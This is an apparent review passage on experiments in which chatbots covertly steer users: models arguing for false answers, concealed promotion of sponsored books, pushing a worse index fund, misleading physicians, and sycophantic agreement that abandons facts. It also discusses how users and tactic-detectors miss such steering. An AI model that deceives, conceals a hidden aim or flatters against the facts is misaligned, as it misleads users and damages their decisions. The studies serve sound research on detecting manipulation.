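A saver usually has to judge an adviser with much less feedback. In *First Impressions Matter* (2018), Agnew and colleagues studied how people choose between financial advisers who disagree, both on topics that clients could easily judge and on harder ones. Advisers who began with good advice on an easy topic kept more of their followers when they later gave bad advice on a hard one. Sobel's theory of credibility describes this danger, and an adviser doesn't need to wait years to exploit it. An adviser who understands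 credit card debt but is hopeless at choosing funds would build up the same undeserved trust without planning to.

### Human and model persuaders compared

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied both the adviser's track record and the feedback. Participants answered thirty two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

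In the first experiment, listeners learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 95 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, listeners got no feedback, and the figures were 90 and 89 per cent. A third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that listeners had answered correctly and were, on average, 95 per cent sure about. With feedback, the always-right adviser talked 67 per cent of them out of the correct answer, and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

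Listeners who got feedback could see that an adviser was often wrong, but they had little idea why. After the first experiment, they rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The adviser that had always been wrong received average ratings of 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions to mislead.

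They arguably had some reason to favour the second explanation. An adviser who was guessing would get four two-option questions in a row wrong only one time in sixteen, so four wrong answers suggest that the adviser knows the right ones. The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the questions were tricky and an honest adviser could share the common misconceptions. The experiment also had no adviser who tried to answer correctly and failed, so a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from the ratings.

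Suspicion did not always change what people did, either. In the third experiment, listeners without feedback rated the always-wrong model as more deceptive than the always-right one, yet they followed its advice at least as often.

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited people to act as advisers alongside a newer model, GPT-5. All the listeners got feedback, and the advisers had been right on either all or half of the first four questions. Nobody told the listeners whether they were talking to a person or a model. Nearly all who had talked to the model recognised it as an AI, but about half of those who had talked to a person also thought they had talked to an AI. Overall, the model persuaded listeners 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers. It also gained much more from a good record. On the last question, the model succeeded 90 per cent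 of the time after a perfect record and 55 per cent after a mixed one, while human advisers succeeded 51 and 45 per cent of the time.

The human advisers had answered the questions beforehand, so the researchers knew when an adviser was arguing against their own answer. The table shows how often advisers persuaded listeners on the last question.

| Adviser | Arguing for a true answer | Arguing for a false answer |
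|---|---|---|
| People, for their own original answer | 56% | 43% |
| People, against their own original answer | 74% | 26% |
| All people | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

Jones and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to argue convincingly for claims they don't believe, which might explain the 26 per cent. But the people who did best of all had originally got the question wrong and then argued for the true answer. If disbelief simply showed, it should have hurt them too, though they may have changed their minds once they had to make the case.

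The listener's own knowledge could explain part of the pattern. On the last question, the adviser always argued against the listener's answer, so an adviser arguing for a false answer they disbelieved faced a listener who had also got the question right. Across the experiments with models, false claims were less persuasive than true ones mainly when listeners were already confident and correct. When listeners were only 50 per cent sure of their answer, true and false claims persuaded them about equally well.

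Some human advisers also made little effort. They failed to argue for their assigned answer in 9 per cent of conversations, and in 6 per cent they gave in, often in their first message. GPT-5 never gave in during 702 conversations. Reluctance is only part of the explanation, because even after the researchers removed these human conversations, the human advisers still did much better with true answers than with false ones (64 against 37 per cent, on first and last questions combined).

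GPT-5 gave no original answer in this experiment to compare with the one it argued for, but Jones and colleagues point out that a model would give the true answer if simply asked. Its false claims were therefore roughly equivalent to claims that a person disbelieves, and they succeeded 63 per cent of the time. This appears to contrast clearly with the results for people, which suggests that models are better than people at defending claims they would otherwise deny. The experiment does not establish this, because the drop in success from true to false claims did not differ reliably between people and the model.

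False statements in a conversation were a more reliable sign that the adviser was defending a false answer than the listeners' judgments were. GPT-5 made false statements in 96 per cent of the conversations where it defended a false answer and in 5 per cent of those where it defended a true one. For people the figures were 88 and 35 per cent. The second figure is higher than the model's because many people invented facts to support correct answers. A good fact-checker would therefore have classified almost all of the model's conversations correctly, but would have wrongly flagged many people who were defending true answers.

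It would do worse on the pitch for fund A, where every statement is true. Advisers in these experiments rarely misled without also saying something false, perhaps because they were allowed to lie and were defending wrong answers. The researchers' coders also agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category. Listeners rated the human and model advisers about equally likely to have been told to mislead. When a person's false claims failed to persuade, it was probably not because the listener had realized that the adviser was being deceptive.

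## Experiments with chatbots given a hidden aim

Jones and colleagues tested their advisers on questions with one right answer, so an adviser defending the wrong one usually had to say something false. Someone choosing a book or a fitness tracker often has several defensible options, and a chatbot can steer them without saying anything untrue. To study this, several research groups have given a model a hidden instruction to favour one option, let people unaware of the instruction talk to it, and recorded what those people chose. Shen and colleagues did the same in their everyday-advice experiment. People usually don't know whether a real adviser's advice is strategic, but these researchers know it is because they wrote the instruction.

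This design measures influence well, but few of the experiments both asked users whether they noticed anything and included an adviser with no hidden aim for comparison.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. A fifth of the books they saw were randomly assigned a hidden "sponsored" status, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. A reader unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

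About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop:

- **Search with placement.** An ordinary search page put sponsored books at the top of the results without saying so.
- **Chat with placement.** A chatbot showed sponsored books first in a row of suggestions, but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion.** The same chatbot had instructions to talk users into choosing sponsored books.
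- **Persuasion with labels.** The chatbot still tried to persuade, but users got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book.
- **Concealed persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade users subtly and hide that it was doing so.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no reliable difference.

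| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot changed little. The large increase came from the instruction to persuade.

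The share of users choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the difference could be due to chance. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about twelve points to a rise of about one. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Labels may help somewhat, but most users who saw them still chose a sponsored book. That choice wasn't necessarily foolish, because the sponsored books were as good as the others, and a reader who liked the sound of one had no strong reason to refuse it just because someone had paid to promote it. A label on the saver's fund A would matter more, because fund A is the worse buy.

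After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering, and those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias. In the persuasion version, 22.3 per cent of users reported bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9 per cent. In the concealed version, the corresponding figures were 14.6 and 68.0 per cent. Scores were low mainly because most users noticed no bias. When users did report bias, the books they named were usually sponsored.

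None of the five versions had an honest chatbot, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate. The placement chatbot comes closest, since it had no instruction to persuade anyone. Its users who reported bias named products with 37.6 per cent accuracy, and dividing the score of 3.6 per cent by that figure implies that about 10 per cent of its users reported bias. The 22 per cent should therefore be compared with a figure closer to 10 per cent than to zero.

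The naming question partly makes up for the lack of an honest chatbot for comparison, because people who are merely suspicious should often name the wrong books. Suppose that everyone who truly spotted the promotion named only sponsored books, and that everyone else who reported bias was right 38 per cent of the time, as with the placement chatbot. Then about two-thirds of those who reported bias in the persuasion version, or 15 per cent of all its users, had really spotted the promotion.

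Even they may have noticed only that the chatbot favoured a book, not that it had a hidden reason. An honest chatbot that rated one novel the best match would also praise it more than the others, and a user asked which book it had favoured would name that novel. The experiment would have needed a chatbot with sincere favourites to count such cases as false alarms.

The 35.1 per cent for the labelled version is harder to interpret. Anyone who had read the labels could have named the sponsored books, so most of the users who scored zero presumably answered "no" when asked about bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Alternatively, some users may not have considered openly labelled advertising to be bias, in which case the score understates how much they knew.

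The instruction to conceal made the chatbot's persuasion harder to notice but also much less effective. Compared with the placement chatbot, open persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34 points and reports of bias by about 13 points, while concealed persuasion raised them by 14 and about 5 points. Both effects were roughly 60 per cent smaller with concealment, so the model seems to have avoided notice largely by persuading less forcefully, rather than by better hiding equally forceful persuasion.

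### How the chatbots favoured a book

Salvi and colleagues also compared how the persuading chatbots described sponsored books and other books in the same conversation. Without the instruction to conceal, the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book lavishly and often told users that it suited their tastes. They added caveats to the other books much more often, or described them so flatly that there seemed no reason to read them. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims.

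The two habits most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to its rivals and describing them flatly. These habits may not have caused the choices, because the chatbots adapted to each user and may have used different methods on people who were easier to persuade. If they did, that would help explain why so few users noticed. A shopper can see that a chatbot praises one book enthusiastically, but she would need to know how much praise the other four deserved to see that it was underselling them.

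The conversations contained evidence of steering that an auditor with a list of the sponsored books could find easily, but that an individual user was badly placed to see. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than the others under open persuasion and 29 words longer under concealed persuasion. The placement chatbot showed almost no such differences.

Users could also take a dollar instead of their book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no reliable differences between versions. The researchers then told users which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion versions, by three points with the placement chatbot, and by about one point with the search page, a drop that could be due to chance. Users who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those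 who had not, which suggests that they learned something from being told that they had not learned from the labels.

### Two funds, one always worse

A sponsored book might suit its reader well. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied a choice much closer to the saver's. It was between two index funds, one of which always left the investor with less money.

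Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Only then did the investor see the fees. One fund charged 2 units on each purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. The other charged 6 units on each purchase and 3 per cent of the final value. Both tracked the same index, so the market's ups and downs affected them equally and only the fees mattered. For an investment of x units per period, the comparison is

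(x − 2) × 0.91 against (x − 6) × 0.97.

Before any market returns, the two funds leave an investor with the same amount when the investment is about 66.7 units. Someone investing 45 units would keep 39.1 with the fund that charged less per purchase and 37.8 with the other. Someone investing 100 would do better with the other fund, keeping 91.2 instead of 89.2. The differences are small, but they don't depend on luck or the investor's risk tolerance.

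The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, and the researchers chose at random which fund it had to promote. When they asked the same model which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 trials. It was therefore hardly ever promoting the worse fund to an investor because it had misjudged which was better.

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so with each kind of adviser.

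| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no provider named | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary people on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisers on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Greubel and colleagues told investors advised by the bank's chatbot that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. They had expected this to make the investors warier of the chatbot, but it made no detectable difference. Listeners in the coin-jar experiment did discount the advice after a disclosure, but they knew that the adviser wanted a high estimate. The investors did not know which fund earned the bank its bonus, so they had reason to be careful but could not tell in which direction to correct. A disclosure that named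 the fund might work better.

Investors also knew that the human advisers received a bonus, and these advisers had less influence than the chatbot. Part of this gap arose because some of the advisers were amateurs. Professionals were nearly as effective as the chatbots at promoting the worse fund, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

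To find out why the chatbots did better, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation on a nine-point scale, without telling it who the adviser was. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the human advisers 4.7. Differences in these ratings could statistically account for most of the gap in influence, though more of the gap was left unexplained when the analysis also included measures of language. The same model had written the chatbots' side of the conversations, so it may rate its own style more highly.

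The experiment provides little evidence about whether investors detected the steering. They rated how much the advice had influenced them, how satisfied they were with it and how confident they felt, but the questionnaire did not ask whether they had noticed any steering. Their choices don't show whether they noticed, either. They followed the chatbot with no named provider 87 per cent of the time when it was right and 66 per cent when it was wrong. Their own judgement of the funds could explain this whole difference without any judgement of the adviser, because investors with no adviser already preferred the better fund by 64 to 36 per cent, an even larger gap.

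Doing well without advice did not protect people either. Among those who invested enough for the fund with the lower percentage fee to be the better one, 87.7 per cent chose correctly without advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share fell to 48.4 per cent. Greubel and colleagues point out that many people may pick the fund with the lower management fee by default, which happened to be right for this group. People who rely on that rule may not know how to respond when a fluent adviser explains why it doesn't apply.

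Investors who had put in smaller amounts did badly without advice because the same rule of thumb misled them. Only 28.1 per cent of them chose the better fund on their own, compared with 74.4 per cent when the chatbot promoted it. General distrust of chatbots would have led more of them to choose the worse fund.

### Bad advice from an adviser people called helpful

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included an adviser with no hidden aim and also recorded users' suspicions. Its 233 participants each imagined themselves in three situations. Some were choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others faced emotional problems, which were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that probably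 didn't exist or a cheap device with a costly subscription.

Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the results of the user's personality test. The neutral adviser was instructed to serve the user's interests. The adviser with a hidden aim had a scoring system that gave 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and nothing for the good one. A third adviser had the same aim and scoring, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

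| Decisions and adviser | Shifted to a harmful option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

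These figures come from the detailed results in the 2025 version of the paper. Its abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral financial adviser, 35.8 per cent, but the gap is still large. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about that version, the hidden aims raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost money or acted on bad advice about a friend.

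The ratings in the helpfulness column are weak evidence that users were fooled, though many surely were. A user who notices that an adviser is steering them may still value its clear explanation of the options. Of those who bought from the adviser with tactics, 78.9 per cent called it helpful and 28.9 per cent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Those figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least a few people must have said both.

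If a researcher still treated "not helpful" as a sign of detection, the hit rate for the financial adviser with a hidden aim but no list of tactics would be 13.2 per cent and the false-alarm rate 2.5 per cent, so the measure would show some detection. For the matching emotional adviser, the rates would be 13.6 and 12.9 per cent, so it would show almost none.

Users can even rate a misleading adviser more highly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot was instructed either to promote the theory or to argue against it. People who heard the case for the theory rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it. These ratings probably measure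 how pleasant or interesting the conversation was rather than whether users detected manipulation, since otherwise users would be doing worse than chance. A chatbot that claims to reveal a conspiracy may be more enjoyable to talk to.

The unprompted suspicions that Sabour and colleagues recorded are better evidence. Participants wrote down their overall impressions, and the researchers looked for comments suggesting that the chatbot had its own agenda. Among people making financial decisions, a few suspected each adviser that had a hidden aim, and nobody suspected the neutral one. In the emotional situations, the differences in suspicion were small enough to be due to chance.

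Both rates may be too low, because nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, and some probably had suspicions they didn't write down. Each group had only about forty people, so the 2.5 per cent for the neutral emotional adviser is one person. The list of tactics seems to have made users more suspicious of the financial adviser without making it more effective, but the rise from 13.2 to 28.9 per cent is only about six people.

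Participants also shifted to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial decisions after talking to the neutral adviser, perhaps because of biases in the model. None of them reported that the adviser had an ulterior motive. This is mildly reassuring, since people did not seem to blame a hidden aim whenever the advice went wrong. But they may not have known that their choices were bad until the researchers explained the correct answers at the end.

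### Manipulative tactics as a warning sign

If the steering chatbots used recognisable tactics, users or software could look for them. In their Google DeepMind studies, Akbulut and colleagues gave their chatbot, Gemini 3 Pro, a covert goal. They also instructed it to use manipulative tactics with some users, and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the others.

Another language model then checked the chatbot's replies in the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other chatbot. But in these conversations, the two chatbots did not differ reliably in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions. In the finance and health studies, the instructions to manipulate improved some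 results but not most.

People were less likely to adopt the chatbot's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or made the user doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some of these may be due to chance. The direction of cause is also unclear. For example, appeals to guilt may put people off, or the chatbot may have made them only when a user was already resisting.

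A detector that looked for these eight tactics would therefore miss most replies from a chatbot that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. It would have several chances to catch such a chatbot in a long conversation, but these studies don't show how often it would wrongly flag an honest chatbot, because they didn't include one.

This fits with Sabour and colleagues' finding that adding tactics to their adviser brought no gain. In both experiments, having a goal mattered more than having a list of tactics. The habits that Salvi and colleagues found in their shopping chatbots are also missing from the list of eight. A flat description of a rival book contains no threat, false promise or appeal to guilt, and it looks suspicious only beside a glowing description of another book.

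### What counts as noticing

Experts do not seem to notice a chatbot's hidden aim much more than shoppers do. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians make diagnostic and treatment decisions about real, anonymized cases from neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. Each physician unknowingly used two versions of the same model, one that steered towards correct options and one that steered towards harmful ones. A consensus of experts had chosen both sets of options in advance.

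Physicians made the harmful decision 49 per cent of the time with the harmful version and 2 per cent of the time with the other version. More experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

About a quarter of the misled physicians noticed something odd, and almost none attributed it to a hidden aim. Their mistake is understandable, because physicians know that language models make errors, and few would expect one to be working against the patient. A physician who thinks the model is merely unreliable might check its next answer more carefully, which would help. But she might look for random errors when the errors all tend to harm the patient.

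How many people appear to notice steering depends heavily on how researchers ask. A direct question about bias may plant the idea and produce false alarms, while a request for general comments misses people who were suspicious but did not say so. Asking which product the chatbot favoured tests whether suspicious participants can identify the bias. Only some of the experiments included a comparison adviser that could reveal false alarms.

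| Experiment | How users could show that they noticed | Comparison adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Direct question about bias, then naming the products | Chatbot that placed sponsored books first but did not argue for them |
| Sabour and colleagues | Comments on their overall impressions | Neutral chatbot |
| Barrit and colleagues | Reporting anything unusual about the AI | The same model steering towards correct decisions |
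| Greubel and colleagues | No question about steering | Chatbot promoting the better fund |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Ratings of qualities such as objectivity and helpfulness | One-sided information cards |
| Costello and colleagues | Ratings of the chatbot and trust in AI | Chatbot arguing against the conspiracy |

Only Sabour and colleagues both included a plainly honest chatbot and reported how many people suspected it. The second version of the physicians' chatbot gave good advice but also steered them, so a physician who suspected an agenda would have been partly right.

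Even the neutral chatbot was a fairly easy comparison, because it was supposed to help users find the good option while the others promoted bad ones. None of these experiments included a chatbot with no hidden aim that mistakenly recommended a bad option, such as the subscription device.

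## Whether users recognise flattering advice

The chatbots that pushed sponsored books or the worse fund had been given a hidden aim. A sycophantic adviser tells listeners what they want to hear and may have no such aim, which makes it harder to notice than a seller.

If the saver is leaning towards fund B and an adviser on commission recommends fund A, the disagreement gives her a reason to ask why, or at least to look at the fees again. If she is leaning towards A and a sycophantic adviser agrees, nothing prompts her to check. An honest adviser would also agree with her whenever she was right, so the agreement doesn't look unusual.

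An auditor also has less evidence to work with. A list of the sponsored books was enough to expose the shopping chatbot's slant. A sycophantic chatbot praises whichever fund each saver wants, so an auditor can detect its slant only by sorting the conversations by what each user wanted. There may be no secret instruction to find, because training a model on users' approval can make it sycophantic without anyone planning it.

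According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), sycophancy in chatbots is mostly reactive, appearing only after the user has revealed an opinion or feeling, and it usually happens in private. There are then no onlookers to notice the flattery, as there are when an employee flatters the boss in a meeting.

Sycophancy can look like disagreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they think they did something wrong. A model that replies "No, you did not" contradicts the user but tells them what they were hoping to hear.

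To recognise sycophancy, a user has to notice that the adviser agrees with them and then judge whether it would have agreed even if they were wrong. People seem to notice agreement well. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones, and participants' impressions helped confirm that each behaved as designed. Judging whether the adviser would have agreed regardless is much harder from a single conversation. To measure how well users do this, researchers would need to include some users who were right and some who were wrong, and ask all of them whether the adviser's agreement was deserved. None of the experiments below did this.

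### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared them 51 per cent of the time on average.

Two experiments then measured the effects of such replies. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single AI reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat some people's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and other people's as unjustified and unacceptable.

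The table compares the average ratings of people who got the agreeable model with those of people who got the disagreeable one.

| Rating | Read one reply | Discussed their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Own behaviour was right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's response | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the AI's honesty and goodwill | 6% higher | 9% higher |
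| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science*, covering three experiments with 2,405 people. They also report that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

Everyone in both experiments received advice, so these gaps don't show that the agreeable model made people more stubborn than they would have been without any. Part of the difference may be due to the disagreeable model persuading people to apologise.

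The closest Cheng and colleagues came to measuring recognition was to count the participants who described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral in their written impressions. Seven per cent did so for the agreeable model and 8 per cent for the disagreeable one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People were about equally likely to call a model objective whether it sided with them or against them. This does not show that users cannot tell flattery from fair judgement, because the disagreeable model in the live conversations was not a fair judge either. It had instructions to find fault whatever the user had done. The researchers did not ask people about objectivity, so the other 92 or 93 per cent may have thought the model biased, or may not have considered the question. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live conversations, so the agreeable model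 may have been right in some of them.

One cue to the flattery was that the agreeable model raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, much less often than the disagreeable model did. A friend reading the conversation might notice the omission quickly, but the user has just told the story from one side and is badly placed to notice that the other is missing.

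### Accuracy and approval

Users' ratings were no better at revealing sycophancy in a comparison of four versions of one chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.4-mini a persona and left the fourth, the baseline, without one. The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was to be supportive but could gently raise concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona was to agree even when that meant getting the facts wrong.

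Naveed and Fain first ran automated tests. In one, they counted how often the model validated users who described personal situations or stated opinions. In another, they gave the model the same conflict described from each side and counted how often it told both parties that they were not at fault. In a third, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions and argued for a wrong or alternative answer.

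| Persona | Validated the user | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50.1% | 19.4% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 78.4% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94.3% | 40.7% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94.3% | 62.7% | 8.7% |

All four personas scored between 53 and 54 per cent on a general knowledge test without user pressure, so differences in knowledge do not explain why some gave up correct answers more easily than others.

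In the first of two user studies, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one of the four personas. They gave the objective persona the lowest ratings. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the baseline. The hard-sycophantic persona, which nearly always gave way in the factual test, did not score statistically significantly lower than the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust.

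However, users had little opportunity to discover the model's weakness. The policy questions had no correct answer for the model to abandon, and a chatbot that gives in to false claims looks reliable to anyone who doesn't make one. Naveed and Fain specify that their participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. Their study also did not vary agreement and warmth separately, so participants may have rated the objective persona lower because of its tone.

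In the second study, 198 people revised two emails with advice from one of the four personas. Those advised by the objective persona added the most words, but their emails were not detectably better than anyone else's. An attentive user would therefore have had little evidence that this less agreeable adviser was worth using.

### Agreement as a sign of good faith

People may notice that an adviser agrees with them and trust the adviser more because of it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person, and would pay out real money according to a winner's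 decision.

Participants rated the model as more sycophantic than the human advisers, by 5.7 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings were consistent with the transcripts, in which the model affirmed the user's plan in 87 per cent of conversations and human advisers in 47 per cent. This is a fairer comparison between people and models than the one with the Reddit forum, because people there are expected to be argumentative, as Maier and colleagues point out.

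The more sycophantic an adviser seemed, the less manipulative people thought it was. The correlation was moderately strong, at −0.41 for the model and −0.40 for human advisers.

The "sycophancy" scale measured only whether the adviser had agreed with the participant's initial opinion and reassured them about their plan, without mentioning flattery or insincerity. Participants who gave high ratings were therefore reporting agreement, which they associated with good faith, rather than calling the adviser insincere but harmless. Most ratings of manipulation were close to the bottom of the scale, which was probably accurate in this experiment because neither kind of adviser had a stake in the donation. Some advisers may also have pressed for a larger donation, which participants could reasonably have experienced as both disagreement and pressure.

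The same habit would harm users if an adviser did have a hidden aim. Such an adviser could avoid suspicion by agreeing with the user on everything unrelated to that aim, while an honest adviser who kept raising objections would seem manipulative.

When the researchers asked the model directly about the donation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated its users. Participants could not have noticed this, because they did not know what the model would have recommended before hearing from them.

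Talking to an adviser had no measurable effect on generosity. People gave £25.80 on average after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no adviser, and these differences could be due to chance.

### Whether slanted framing changes decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 30 kinds of decision with 1,510 Americans, from sharing money with a stranger to estimating a tax bill. Each participant faced ten of them. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to one of two chatbots. One was designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, and the other had an added instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

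The ordinary chatbot was clearly slanted, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. If users took the advice at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent of them expected this divergence.

Instead, the two groups ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, about a fifth of the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions and decided alone. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and most of the convergence disappeared. Even then, people's choices were no further apart than those of people who decided alone.

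One explanation is that users expect flattery and allow for it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user who knows how sycophantic chatbots usually are can correct for that slant and still learn something, as the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model can when she knows her adviser's bias. The user does not correct for slant beyond the usual level. This fits the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot and the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less.

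If this is right, users can partly protect themselves without recognising specific flattery. But the experiment doesn't establish that participants were correcting for a slant, because the reported results don't include a question about whether they noticed one. The chatbot also gave them useful facts. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary version made people more accurate, which could bring the answers of people with opposite leanings closer together even if they believed everything the chatbot said.

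Participants' ratings weakly suggest that they noticed the extra sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful, but only by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. That difference is far too small to identify a sycophantic adviser from one person's rating.

These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared an agreeable model with a disagreeable one rather than with no adviser. The subject of the advice may also matter. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity is involved, and a quarrel with a friend involves identity more than a tax calculation does.

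### Checks that users invented

Outside the laboratory, some users have worked out their own tests for flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, 2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, and looked for how people said they had caught the chatbot flattering them.

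The simplest way to spot flattery was to watch for words of praise, such as a reply that calls a routine question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". This catches a flattering tone but not necessarily slanted advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, of their three measures of sycophancy, flattering language was the weakest predictor of how much people's choices converged and the share of supporting arguments was the strongest. A user who tells a chatbot to stop complimenting them may get the same one-sided arguments without the most visible warning sign.

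Other users tested ChatGPT with questions they already knew the answer to. One who relied on it for a startup deliberately proposed ideas with weak business logic and reported that ChatGPT supported them regardless of merit. This is good evidence that its approval was unreliable, but not that it was flattering the user, because it might have been bad at judging business plans. The user could have checked by presenting the same plans as a rival's and seeing whether the assessment changed.

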